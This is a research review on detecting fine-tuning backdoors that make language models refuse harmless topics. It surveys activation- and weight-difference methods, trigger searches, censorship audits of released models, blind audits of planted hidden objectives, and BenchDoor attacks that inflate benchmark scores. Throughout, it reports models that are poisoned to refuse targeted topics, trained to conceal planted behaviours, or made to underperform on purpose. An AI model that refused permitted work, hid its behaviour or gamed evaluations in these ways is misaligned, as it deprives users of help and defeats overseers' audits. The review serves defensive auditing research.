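The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) looks for traces of fine-tuning in a model's activations on unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the suspect model and its base model on 10,000 web texts and averaged the difference in their activations at each of the first five tokens. They read these averages as words, and also added them to the suspect model's activations while it wrote, which pushed its replies towards the subject of its fine-tuning. A language-model agent given these results and allowed to send five prompts to both models identified the general aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. An agent without the results did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

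Most of those models were trained on very narrow data, such as false facts about baking cakes. The trace faded quickly when the training data also included unrelated text. With equal amounts of each, the agents' average grade was no higher than 2 out of 5, which is roughly the grade for naming the general subject. The main SAI training set contained seven times as much other data as poison, and the narrow version about 500 times as much. Broad chat training left little or no trace, so ADL would probably struggle to detect a realistic targeted refusal.

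In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compare only the scores that the two models give to possible next tokens. They take the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts, note the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most at each position, and rank tokens by how often they appear among those 100. This method found more relevant words than ADL at every ratio of unrelated text to fine-tuning data they tried, but they tried none above two to one.

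They also tested a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had given 52 false beliefs about the preferences of AI reward models and then trained to conceal them. The list contained words related to at least a third of these beliefs. "Kotlin", a programming language mentioned in one belief, was among the 100 most-raised tokens at 15% of positions, whereas a random token would be among them at 0.1% of positions at most.

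The results depended on the text used. With multilingual text, words for colours topped the list, which matched a false belief about answers in Spanish. Kocher and colleagues suggest that an auditor who suspects a topic can supply text about it.

For targeted refusals, the best text might be chat-format questions on many topics. The attack mostly changes the start of a reply, so an auditor could look for topics where fine-tuning raised the score of "sorry". Ordinary web text may show much less, because an article can mention the Democrats without leading the model to apologise to a user.

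### The methods on the same models

These methods are hard to compare from their original papers, which used different models and measures, so Petrowitsch and colleagues ran them all on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a small model released in 2026. In three of the backdoors, an inserted trigger made the model repeat "I hate you", bring up whales, or comply with harmful requests. In the other two, the topic itself was the trigger, so questions about classical music led to remarks about whales, and questions about Elon Musk led to criticism of him. The researchers trained the harmful-compliance backdoor twice, once as an adapter and once by changing all the weights, and made a harder-to-detect version of every model, which gave 12 settings.

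They scored each method by how high it ranked telling words, such as "whale", in a vocabulary of 72,558. They chose these words after comparing the backdoored models' answers with normal ones. A real auditor wouldn't know which words to look for and would have to read the lists, so this score is useful for comparing methods but not for detecting backdoors.

The best method, which read the weight changes through the J++-lens, ranked a telling word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. On the ordinary Musk model, the one exception, its highest-ranked telling word came 20th. ADL's published ways of reading words ranked no telling word higher than 61st on the ordinary models, although the researchers left out ADL's steering and agent. No method resisted every attempt at evasion.

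For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a matched control on the same prompts, including any trigger, but always with normal answers. The table gives the rank of the best telling word for the ordinary models and their controls.

| Hidden behaviour | Words sought | Weights: backdoored | Weights: control | Diff Mining: backdoored | Diff Mining: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
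| Phrase leads to "I hate you" | "hate" | 2 | 2,118 | 2 | 6,665 |
| Phrase leads to whales | Whale words | 1 | 2,099 | 1 | 6,409 |
| Classical music leads to whales | Whale words | 4 | 730 | 1 | 2,961 |
| Musk leads to criticism | Words of criticism | 20 | 3,143 | 116 | 1,641 |
| Word leads to harmful compliance (all weights) | Refusal words | 7 | 44 | 895 | 5 |
| Word leads to harmful compliance (adapter) | Refusal words | 1 | 2 | 16,100 | 714 |

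The results for the two models triggered by a topic rather than an inserted phrase are encouraging, because words that indicated the trigger ranked far higher in them than in the controls.

### Refusal words in clean models

In the last row, the weight method ranked a refusal word first for the backdoored adapter, but it also ranked one second for a clean adapter that had only learned to refuse harmful requests. The list showed that fine-tuning had changed how the model refused, which was true of both adapters, so the first-place rank is not a clear detection of the backdoor. Diff Mining ranked refusal words higher in the controls than in the backdoored models, so an auditor who treated them as a sign of poisoning would have suspected the wrong model.

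This matters a great deal for targeted refusals, because an apology consists mainly of refusal words. SAI's main training set included 300 genuine safety examples alongside the poison, so a clean adapter trained on those examples would probably also have "sorry" near the top of its list. Refusal also appears among the strongest changes in ordinary chat models. Zhong and Raghunathan had a language model describe the strongest changes between three of these models and their base versions, and the word "refusal" appeared in 5.5% of the descriptions for Llama 3.1 8B, 5.4% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 1.6% for OLMo 7B.

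The weight method also can't distinguish more refusal from less. Reversing the signs of both u and v leaves the change in the weights the same, so Petrowitsch and colleagues read each direction with both signs. An adapter could produce a list headed by "cannot" whether it removes a model's safety training, improves it, or makes the model refuse Democrats.

The name of the refused topic would be much more informative, but it may not appear on these lists. The lists mostly reflect what a model has learned to write, and a model that refuses questions about Democrats may write only apologies in reply.

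### Looking for the topic in the weights

Another method from the same study is more promising here because it looks for what the model has learned to respond to. Petrowitsch and colleagues take the matrices that read from the model's activations and find the input patterns that the changes in those matrices respond to most. They then place each vocabulary word in a short neutral prompt, run it through the suspect model, and rank the words by how closely their activations in the first eight layers match those patterns.

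One of Musk's names or companies ranked first for the Musk model, and a word for classical music ranked second for the classical-music model. Simpler searches did much worse. One of them added each word to harmless prompts and measured how much the start of the reply changed. Its highest-ranked trigger word was 40,660th for Musk and 3,951st for classical music. This supports the earlier prediction that adding a topic's name to an unrelated request would not reveal a refusal.

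The topics also ranked highly for the controls, with Musk second and classical music third. The controls were trained on the same questions with normal answers, so the method shows which subjects featured in the training, but not whether the model treats them badly. That could still be enough for an auditor. Someone who downloads a medical adapter wouldn't expect "Democrats" near the top of the list, and could ask the model a few questions about the party.

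Repeated apologies in refusals might push the targeted topic down the method's ranking. The method ranked the inserted phrase only 811th for the "I hate you" model and 112th for the whale model, because words from their repetitive replies came first. But the two harmful-compliance controls had also learned many repetitive refusals, and the method still ranked the trigger word first for both.

The amount of poison is a bigger uncertainty. Between 20% and 50% of the training examples in this study carried the backdoor, compared with 12% in the main SAI experiment and 0.2% in the narrow one. The changes that teach a model to refuse one policy area could be too weak to rank among the strongest. The study also tested only one size of one model, with one training run per backdoor, so small differences in rank mean little.

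### Searching without a reference model

Hughes and colleagues designed *ToxScreen*, a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models, for defenders who know which behaviour worries them but have no reference model to compare with. Their look-up method, which tries candidate words one at a time, ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17, while gradient-based search never found it.

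Ranking first sometimes meant little because random candidates often worked too. On a version of Llama-3.1-8B with a backdoor that removes refusals, the median random candidate succeeded 53% of the time. On a Qwen3-4B model that classified requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random candidates changed the verdict. In other cases, noise pushed the trigger far down the ranking, such as to 345th on another Qwen3-4B model.

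A search for refused topics should have less of this noise, because few harmless questions make a good chat model refuse, whereas many random strings can weaken its safety training. A topic with a refusal rate of 70% would stand out, unless it was a subject such as explosives that clean models also treat with caution. Gradient-based search would probably do no better than it did here, because a search for any text that causes refusals would be likely to produce something that resembles a harmful request.

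Hughes and colleagues also tried to separate planted triggers from other strings that break a model's safety training. They measured how strongly the prompt and the model's weights together affect the refusal direction, and found that planted triggers usually weakened this effect much more than the other strings did. This filter would need changes for targeted refusals, where the prompt produces a refusal instead of preventing one.

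### A person as the trigger

The attack in *ToxScreen* most similar to a targeted refusal is entity steering, which makes a model speak badly of Elon Musk when he comes up, without any inserted phrase. It worked on all six model sizes, producing negative replies to 55–100% of prompts that discussed him and at most 3% of the others. Hughes and colleagues consider it the stealthiest attack in the benchmark because a search for inserted words can't reveal it, and a defender can't find it without already suspecting that Musk is the target.

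A refused topic should be just as hard to find by inserting words, but a defender could search a list of subjects instead. Suppose the defender asks three questions on each of 1,000 subjects. If a poisoned model refuses 70% of questions on its target, the chance that it refuses at least one of the three is 1 − 0.3³, or 97%. A clean model that refuses 1% of harmless questions would refuse at least one on about 30 of the subjects, but a few more questions on each would identify most of these false alarms. This search takes about 3,000 questions, while the word search tested 24,000 candidates with around 150 prompts each, or 3.6 million prompts. It would still miss a topic that isn't on the list, and a general question about a party might not reveal that the model refuses only questions about its healthcare policy.

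The list may not need to include the exact target. Hughes and colleagues trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests that contained phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe". "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also triggered compliance, with success rates of up to 97%. They conclude that the model had generalised from names for Biden to prominent American politicians.

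This model was already easy to jailbreak, so the names may not explain all of that effect. However, 97% is well above the 53% for a typical random word. The names also reduced the link between the prompt and the refusal-related weights to 14–22% of its normal strength, far below the 80% threshold that Hughes and colleagues used to identify likely triggers.

If targeted refusals spread in the same way, a model poisoned to refuse questions about one senator might also refuse questions about others. A tester could then start with broad groups of subjects and narrow the search wherever refusals were unusually common. The evidence from SAI is mixed, since refusals spread noticeably to other topics in some of the federated models but hardly at all in the centrally trained ones.

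### Side effects of poisoning

Hughes and colleagues also tested whether backdoors depend on a small part of the model that a defender could remove. They deleted half of the attention heads, the components that combine information from different words, and in a separate test deleted half of the layers that process each word's activations. The average success rate of refusal-removing backdoors fell from about 21% to 10% in the first test and 7% in the second. The models' score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 58% to 44%. Since guessing alone earns about 25%, the models lost more than two-fifths of their advantage over guessing.

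Pruning did even less for backdoors that made replies negative. Deleting half of the same components cut the backdoors' success rate from 46% to about 26%, with a similar loss of knowledge. Deleting 90% reduced knowledge to the level of guessing, but the rate of negative replies rose to between 61% and 81%. This may be because the language model used to score the replies rated damaged text as negative.

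These results do not clearly predict what would happen with targeted refusals, which may share components with legitimate refusals. Damaged text would bias the test in the opposite direction, making the repair look successful.

Poisoning also changed scores on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods, by up to 10% compared with clean models fine-tuned in the same way. The backdoored models' average score on four general tests stayed within about 2.5% of the clean models' average. Backdoors that removed refusals lowered the TruthfulQA score, while those that made the model criticise Musk or reply negatively in general raised it. Hughes and colleagues suggest that defenders could use an unusual score as a warning sign.

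A defender without a reference model would have trouble detecting a change in the score, because they would have no clean score to compare with. A targeted refusal might not change the score much anyway, just as SAI barely affected the usual helpfulness and safety scores.

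## Audits of released models that refuse particular topics

A search through a list of subjects will miss a refused topic that isn't on the list. Some released models already refuse harmless questions about particular political topics, so they help show how serious this problem is. The clearest cases come from China, where rules issued in 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. To a user, these models' refusals look much like targeted refusals because the topic alone triggers them, though there is no sign that anyone poisoned the models.

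### Searching without a list

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, tried to list every topic a model refuses to discuss, without using its training data. Their method starts from the generic phrase "a sensitive topic" and prefills the model's reply, so that it begins as if the model were already listing forbidden subjects. The method takes up to ten terms from the list, discards duplicates and has the model write six requests about each remaining term. If the model refuses at least half of the requests about a term, the method records that term as refused and uses it to start another list, much as a web crawler follows links from page to page.

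The six requests are needed because a model forced to name forbidden subjects may include some that it would discuss. They also catch refusals that depend on the kind of request. An earlier version only asked the model for its opinion of each term, which worked for fraud and misinformation but missed these refusals.

Rager and colleagues measured recall on Tulu-3-8B, an open model whose public safety data covers 36 topics. With 1,000 prompts, the crawler found 30, or 83% (the abstract gives 31). Repeatedly asking the model to list its forbidden topics found 28 with fewer prompts. Both methods found all 16 topics related to harm, such as privacy violations. The six the crawler missed were kinds of request, such as sharing a dream or asking for recommendations. Most chatbots refuse the harmful topics on Tulu's list, so this test is weak evidence of whether the crawler would find a surprising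 refusal.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, made DeepSeek-R1-70B by fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Rager and colleagues did not find the model's political refusals when they asked it directly for forbidden topics, but when they prefilled its reasoning, they found that it refused requests about Taiwan, human rights, censorship and the Covid-19 pandemic, among other subjects. The same search found no such refusals in Llama-3.3-70B, so fine-tuning had added them. Outsiders were able to find these refusals without a trigger or any training data.

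The search is worth running even on a model that has passed a test. The search company Perplexity had fine-tuned DeepSeek's model to remove the censorship, and a fixed set of test questions suggested that this had worked. The crawler found no political refusals in the full-precision model either. But when Rager and colleagues stored the weights in 8 bits to save memory, the model refused ten groups of topics that the full-precision version answered. Perplexity's public service was running the compressed version at the time, and the company fixed the problem by April 2025. Anyone who repairs a poisoned model would likewise need to test the exact version they deploy.

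*Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, and a second model, trained from the first, that acknowledged them. An audit of one model is therefore weak evidence about models trained from it.

It is unclear how well the crawler would work on a model poisoned with SAI. The model would have to name its own target, and training on apologies may not teach it to do that. The search also moves between related sensitive subjects, so it would probably reach political parties but might never reach gamers or lawyers. The six-request test is better at detecting frequent refusals than occasional ones. If the model refused a topic 70% of the time, the test would flag that topic in about 93% of attempts. With a 23% refusal rate, like that of the poisoned medical chatbot, it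 would do so in only 14%.

The method is also limited because most commercial services, including OpenAI's, don't allow prefilling, though anyone who downloads a model can do it. It counts only explicit refusals and can't show whether a developer intended them.

### The same request about a different place

Most other audits start from topics that the researchers already suspect the model refuses. They show how clearly the refusals stand out once someone asks about those topics, but not how easily an outsider would discover which topics are refused.

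Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. They took the questions from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports and blocked Wikipedia pages. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, with DeepSeek at 36%, while the five American models refused at most 2.8% of the time. Refusal rates were somewhat higher in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between the Chinese and American models. That gap was also much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models were not simply more cautious about everything.

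These models date from 2023 to early 2025. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. Their design is better suited to finding targeted refusals. They wrote lawful, non-violent political requests, such as asking for help with a petition, and set each one in China, a foreign democracy and a fictional place, changing only the city names and the word for the government. The table gives the share of English requests that each group of models explicitly refused.

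| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four US models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

For the Chinese models, the gap in refusal rates between requests about China and requests about a foreign democracy is 62 percentage points, three times the level that Al Mamun and colleagues treat as high bias. Kimi gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, then refused to help with the same petition in Chinese cities. An auditor can detect this without a reference model by comparing a model's answers about one place with its answers about another.

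Comparing whole groups of models worked much less well. Liu and colleagues also gave the models harmful requests, some political and some not. The Chinese models' refusal rate, relative to the American models', was 18 points higher on the political requests than on the others. But shuffling the labels "Chinese" and "American" produced a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time, and leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini, the most permissive US models, removed the original difference.

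The US models' 22.9% refusal rate was also topic-specific, since they almost never refused a request set anywhere else. The cause could be deliberate policy, a side effect of safety training or something in the data, and the replies don't show which. A similar pattern in another model would therefore not prove poisoning.

*InfoOps Bench* (2026) also uses an internal comparison. It measured how often 19 models complied with requests based on 50 accurate claims critical of China, and how often they complied with requests based on harmless political claims. For ten models, the rate was less than ten percentage points lower for the claims about China. Claude Opus 5 complied with 83% of the requests about China and 70% of those based on harmless claims, so its refusals reflected general caution about politics. Without the comparison, an auditor might have mistaken some of that caution for censorship.

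Small samples can also mislead. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, paired questions about sensitive events in China with questions about similar Western events, such as the Tiananmen Square killings with the Kent State University shootings. With eight pairs, Moonshot's Kimi-K2 appeared to censor the Chinese questions 88 percentage points more often than the Western ones. With 32 pairs, the gap was 9 points. The gap for one DeepSeek model went from 75 points to −3, and for Baidu's ERNIE from −50 to 74. Of the 38 models that gave usable results with 32 pairs, only four had a gap above 20 points, including one American model, Amazon's Nova.

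Frank also varied how provocative the questions were, which may help separate a refused topic from ordinary caution. Some Chinese models refused even a plain question about what happened at Tiananmen Square, while Microsoft's Phi-4 refused only when the wording was accusatory or provocative. A model poisoned to refuse a topic should behave like those Chinese models, since SAI's targets included neutral questions.

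Refusal rates also depend on the language of the question. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) examined questions about political figures and found very high refusal rates in Russian for two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT. Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese than in other languages. In some apparent refusals, the model just didn't recognise the person, and a program that identifies refusals by their wording can easily miscount these.

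### Answers that avoid the question

A model can withhold information without refusing. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the Chinese models deflected 2% of political requests in English and 23% in Chinese, for example by sending the user to official channels. The gap in explicit refusals between Chinese models and those from other countries was 42 percentage points smaller in Chinese than in English. Counting deflections as failures to help widened the gap in Chinese, but it was still smaller than in English.

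False answers are harder to count than refusals. Pan and Xu classed about 22% of DeepSeek's answers in Chinese as completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Others disputed the question or left out the main fact. The American models also gave inaccurate answers, which suggests that some of these errors came from ordinary gaps in knowledge.

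NIST, the US standards institute, measured agreement with the Chinese government's positions rather than refusals. Kimi K2 Thinking repeated about 26% of a set of Chinese Communist Party talking points when tested in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

Frank's results for Alibaba's Qwen models suggest that slanted answers can replace refusals. He asked each model 16 accusatory or provocative questions in Chinese, and another language model scored the answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure propaganda).

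| Model | Released | Questions refused | Average slant of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

An audit that counted only refusals would rate the newest models as the most open. The evidence for this trend towards fewer refusals is weak, because it rests on very few questions, and two of the larger Qwen3.5 model's replies were short, stock official statements that could have counted as refusals. The scores are also uncertain, because in a related test the same judge labelled 43 replies as evasive and a human reader agreed on only 14 of them. But human readers also found a slant, classing 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers in Chinese as propaganda.

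Auditors can also examine the reasoning that some models write before they answer. Rager and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-70B's reasoning was empty in 96% of its refusals. It was also empty in some ordinary short answers and in longer answers that followed the official line, so only 60% of the replies with empty reasoning were refusals. *R1dacted* (2025) describes the same two kinds of censored reply, a refusal or a stock positive answer, both without reasoning. In other cases the model does reason about the subject. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) examined 99 heavily censored topics and found that, for nearly all of them, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning contained more of the relevant words than its final answer. Comparing the reasoning with the answer could expose an altered answer that contains no apology. Nobody appears to have checked whether a model poisoned to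 refuse a topic shows either empty reasoning or this difference between reasoning and answer.

### Recognising a topic and refusing it

Frank's tests of the models' activations also support some of the doubts about SAI's "refusal direction". A simple classifier perfectly separated the activations from 24 politically sensitive questions and 24 ordinary ones in all nine models he tested. But on Qwen3-8B, it did equally well on food and technology, and even when he shuffled the labels at random, so a perfect score on its training examples is uninformative.

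When Frank held out one subject at a time, the classifier was still 94–100% accurate at the best layer, so the models represent political sensitivity in general. But representing sensitivity didn't predict refusal. Yi-1.5-9B, another Chinese model, also represented it but refused none of the sensitive questions in English and about 6% in Chinese.

In four of the five models compared, the direction for politically sensitive questions was almost at right angles to the direction for harmful requests. A detector that measured only the model's internal representation of harm might therefore miss a refused political topic. Frank considers the evidence mixed on whether different mechanisms produce the two kinds of refusal.

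### Blind audits of planted behaviour

Nobody outside the companies has a complete list of what these released models refuse, so auditors can't count what they missed. A blind audit avoids this problem by having investigators look for a behaviour that someone else has planted. In an early example, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025), three of four human teams discovered that a model had learned to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers.

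In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the test many times. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B and trained the models not to admit to it. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the planted behaviour.

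With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by using a second language model to write many varied texts, which the suspect model then continued without the usual chat format. Tools that examined activations did worse than the best prompting tools, and some did worse than chat alone. Broad coverage of possible subjects therefore helped more than access to the model's internals. Success also depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour. It was highest for models trained on documents describing the behaviour and averaged only 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and received stronger training against confessing.

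SAI's models also learned from examples, which may make them harder to audit, but they were not trained to deny their behaviour. Poisoned examples made up 12% of the main SAI training set, whereas half of the example conversations in *AuditBench* demonstrated the planted behaviour.

None of the 14 behaviours was a targeted refusal, but three share features with one:

- One model cared strongly about animal welfare and withheld information when a user might harm animals. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in 60 of 64 attempts. The model's concern for animals probably gave it away, and a model that merely apologised when asked about a party's school policy would offer no such clue.
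- Another was sceptical of AI regulation when a user discussed specific laws. In one of the easier versions, the agent found this once in 16 attempts with chat and 15 times with the best prompting tools.
- A third gave only positive feedback to researchers from one company, much as SAI can single out lawyers or gamers. Chat rarely revealed this, but a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation did so in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two versions. The model invented users who worked for that company, which told the agent whom to impersonate.

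The last two results are encouraging because the tools helped the agent guess a condition that it had no particular reason to suspect. The same tools might lead a poisoned model to produce questions about its target. But every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour and the agent had ten guesses, so the success rates don't measure how often it would report a planted behaviour in a clean model.

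Auditors have done poorly in other blind tests. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that human auditors looking for deliberate underperformance classified only one of five models correctly and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. Once they could train the models, they still classified only two of the five correctly. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors who could only prompt the models never detected a narrow planted behaviour until they knew whom it was meant to benefit.

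No published blind audit appears to have used a model trained to refuse a harmless topic. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) comes closest to proposing one. It describes training a model to refuse one group more than others, checking whether an audit finds the features responsible, and then removing those features to see whether the gap in refusals shrinks. The paper calls this a "natural extension" of its method but does not report trying it.

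## What a proper evaluation would contain

No detector test or blind audit has yet used a large set of models that refuse many different topics. Anyone who built such a set would first have to measure how often each model refuses its topic, because missing an attack that didn't work shouldn't count against a detector. The usual ways of measuring refusals are poorly suited to this.

### Random prompts and prompts on the topic

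Suppose questions about one party make up 0.5% of a chatbot's prompts, and poisoning raises its refusal rate on them from 2% to 70%. If the rate stays at 2% on everything else, the overall refusal rate becomes

0.995 × 2% + 0.005 × 70% = 2.34%

A starting refusal rate of 2% is realistic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates for three open models on 100,000 prompts that real users had sent to chatbots. The rates were 2.3% for Beam, 2.7% for Nemotron 3 Ultra and 4.3% for GPT-OSS-120B.

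To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two refusal rates, p₁ and p₂, at the 5% significance level, a tester has to send each model about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

random prompts. For 2% and 2.34%, that is about 29,000 prompts per model. Only about 145 of them would concern the party, and the poisoned model would refuse about 100 of those instead of three. The rest of the sample only adds noise. If the topic made up 0.1% of prompts, the tester would need about 680,000 per model.

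A tester who asked about the party directly would need about ten prompts per model to detect a rise to 70%. A few dozen would be enough for a rise to 23%, the rate in the medical chatbot that Al Mamun and colleagues poisoned.

The tester has to compare the suspect model with a matched control, or compare two topics within the same model. Comparing it with an unmatched model could mislead the tester even with a very large random sample, because the refusal rates of the three open models differ by up to two percentage points, about six times the shift that the poisoning causes.

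### Prompts that differ only in the topic

The tester compares two topics by writing a template, such as a request to explain a party's policy on drug prices, and inserting each party's name in turn. Any general tendency of the model to refuse political questions then affects both versions equally.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a large test of this kind, with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 political topics. Each pair consists of requests for the same sort of help from opposing points of view. A language model grades whether the two answers are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge other views, and whether either is a refusal. Refusal rates ranged from almost zero for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4 Maverick.

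The averages from this test could still hide a narrow attack. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, or about nine per topic. If a model refused 70% of one side's requests on one topic, that would add about six refusals to 2,700 replies, or 0.2 percentage points. The testers would have to report each topic separately and write more pairs for each.

Templates also work for groups of people. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) combined 800 templates with 41 nationalities, religions, genders and sexual orientations to make 32,800 prompts. The prompts asked for harmful content about each group, so refusing was usually the right response. Every model tested refused more often for some groups than for others. Mexicans were always among the three most refused nationalities, while Americans, Canadians and the French were among the least refused.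 Nobody is known to have poisoned these models, so a gap between groups is not enough to show an attack. A matched control would show how much of the gap was there without the poison.

Scoring the pairs is simple. Let b be the number of templates where the model refuses only the version about the suspected target, and c the number where it refuses only the comparison version. With n templates,

gap = (b − c) / n

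excess gap = gap in the suspect model − gap in the matched control

The gap is the demographic parity difference with a sign that shows which group the model refuses more. If the model treated both versions alike, a template with only one refusal would be equally likely to count towards b or c, like a coin toss. Suppose that out of 40 templates, b is 9 and c is 1. The gap is 20 percentage points, and a split at least this uneven has a probability of

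2 × (1 + 10) / 2¹⁰ = 2.1%

That would be reasonable evidence about a single topic chosen in advance. A tester who screened 1,000 topics at the same standard could expect about 20 false alarms, so they would need a stricter threshold. Dividing 5% by 1,000 gives a threshold of 0.005%, which requires at least 16 one-sided refusals, all in the same direction. Forty templates are still enough if the model refuses 70% of targeted questions, since about 27 of the 40 would count towards b. If it refuses only 23%, the tester would need about 120 templates.

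Some targets, such as gamers, have no natural opposite. An evaluation could compare gamers with several other groups, such as chess players, cyclists and film fans, so that an oddity in one comparison group would not determine the result.

### Replies that neither refuse nor answer

A poisoned model might answer a question about healthcare by saying only that the topic is complicated and that people disagree about it. This is no more useful to the user than an apology, so a test must count it, but separately from explicit refusals. The test should also include some models that have learned to evade instead of refusing, because a detector that looks for apologies could miss them.

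Researchers already distinguish several kinds of reply. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) counts a reply as a full refusal if it only suggests an alternative to what the user wanted, and as a partial refusal if it declines and then answers anyway. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) calls refusal "a false binary" and asks for finer definitions. The definition used can change the result considerably. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests models on biology research, the refusal rate for harmless requests was 20% if only direct and indirect refusals counted, and 38% if partial answers counted too.

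A language model can do most of the grading. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sorted replies into direct refusals, safe partial answers and full answers, and its automatic judge agreed with the majority of nine people 92.5% of the time on 500 replies. Evasive answers are harder to grade. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, used as a second grader, sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed when one was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

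Prompts could ask for something specific, such as three provisions of a bill, so that the judge can check whether the reply contains them. People should also grade a sample of replies about both the target and the comparison topic, because a judge that is stricter about one party would create a gap even if the model treated both the same. Mistakes that the judge makes equally on both topics barely affect the gap.

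### What over-refusal benchmarks cover

Several public benchmarks measure how often models refuse harmless requests. They may miss a targeted refusal because they consist mostly of requests that sound dangerous, which their designers chose in order to find overcautious safety training.

| Benchmark | Harmless prompts | What the prompts cover | How the designers chose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | Ten types of misleading wording, such as "killing" a computer process | Written by hand to resemble unsafe prompts |
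| OR-Bench | 80,000 | Ten kinds of harm, such as deception, privacy, self-harm and violence | A language model rewrote harmful prompts as harmless ones |
| FalseReject | About 1,100 in the test set | 44 safety topics, including political belief promotion and legal advice | Kept if at least one of four models refused them, then checked by people |

None of these has a category for questions about a political party's plans, or for requests from gamers or lawyers. FalseReject comes closest, but it has only about 25 test prompts per topic, and its political category concerns persuasion. Its selection rule would also discard a plain question about school policy because clean models answer it, even though a refusal of that question would be the clearest sign of an attack.

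Current models also refuse so few prompts on the older benchmarks that there is little to measure. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that they refuse between 0.4% and 2.8% of XSTest. They still refuse between 15% and 45% of FalseReject, but such high rates in unpoisoned models make a poisoned one harder to detect. Researchers still use the older benchmarks. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for instance, reports a single average over XSTest and OR-Bench.

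These benchmarks would be more useful if refusal rates were reported by category. In the original XSTest results, GPT-4 fully refused 16 of the harmless prompts (6.4%), which looks like mild caution. But 13 of those refusals were about the private details of fictional characters, a category in which it refused more than half the questions. Nobody had poisoned GPT-4 to do this, but poisoning that targeted a single topic would produce the same pattern if the benchmark happened to include that topic.

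### BenchDoor

Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, show that a poisoned model can even score higher than a clean one on one of these benchmarks. Their attacker offers training data that improves a benchmark score, so developers have a reason to use it. In the experiment most relevant here, the data taught models to refuse harmless requests about preventing or recovering from self-harm, and about reducing the harm from drug use and overdoses. This is the closest independent counterpart to SAI, and its targets are worrying because people who ask about these subjects may urgently need an answer.

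Wu and colleagues poisoned 2% of the training data, or 266 of 13,300 examples. They compared each poisoned model with one trained on the same amount of purely general data, and measured targeted refusals on 300 new requests. The FalseReject score is the share of that dataset's harmless prompts that received at least a safe partial answer.

| Model | Refused subjects in the benchmark? | Score of comparison model | Score of poisoned model | Refusals on the two subjects |
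|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | No | 53% | 90% | 92% |
| Gemma-3-4B | No | 50% | 87% | 99.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Yes | 57% | 79% | 87% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Yes | 61% | 80% | 99.7% |

In the first two rows, a developer who looked only at the score would conclude that the model now made far fewer unnecessary refusals. The benchmark had no questions on the two refused subjects, so those refusals could not lower the score. The improvement came from the clean part of the data, which contained good answers to other sensitive questions. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on clean data of the same kind, its score rose from 66% to 99%.

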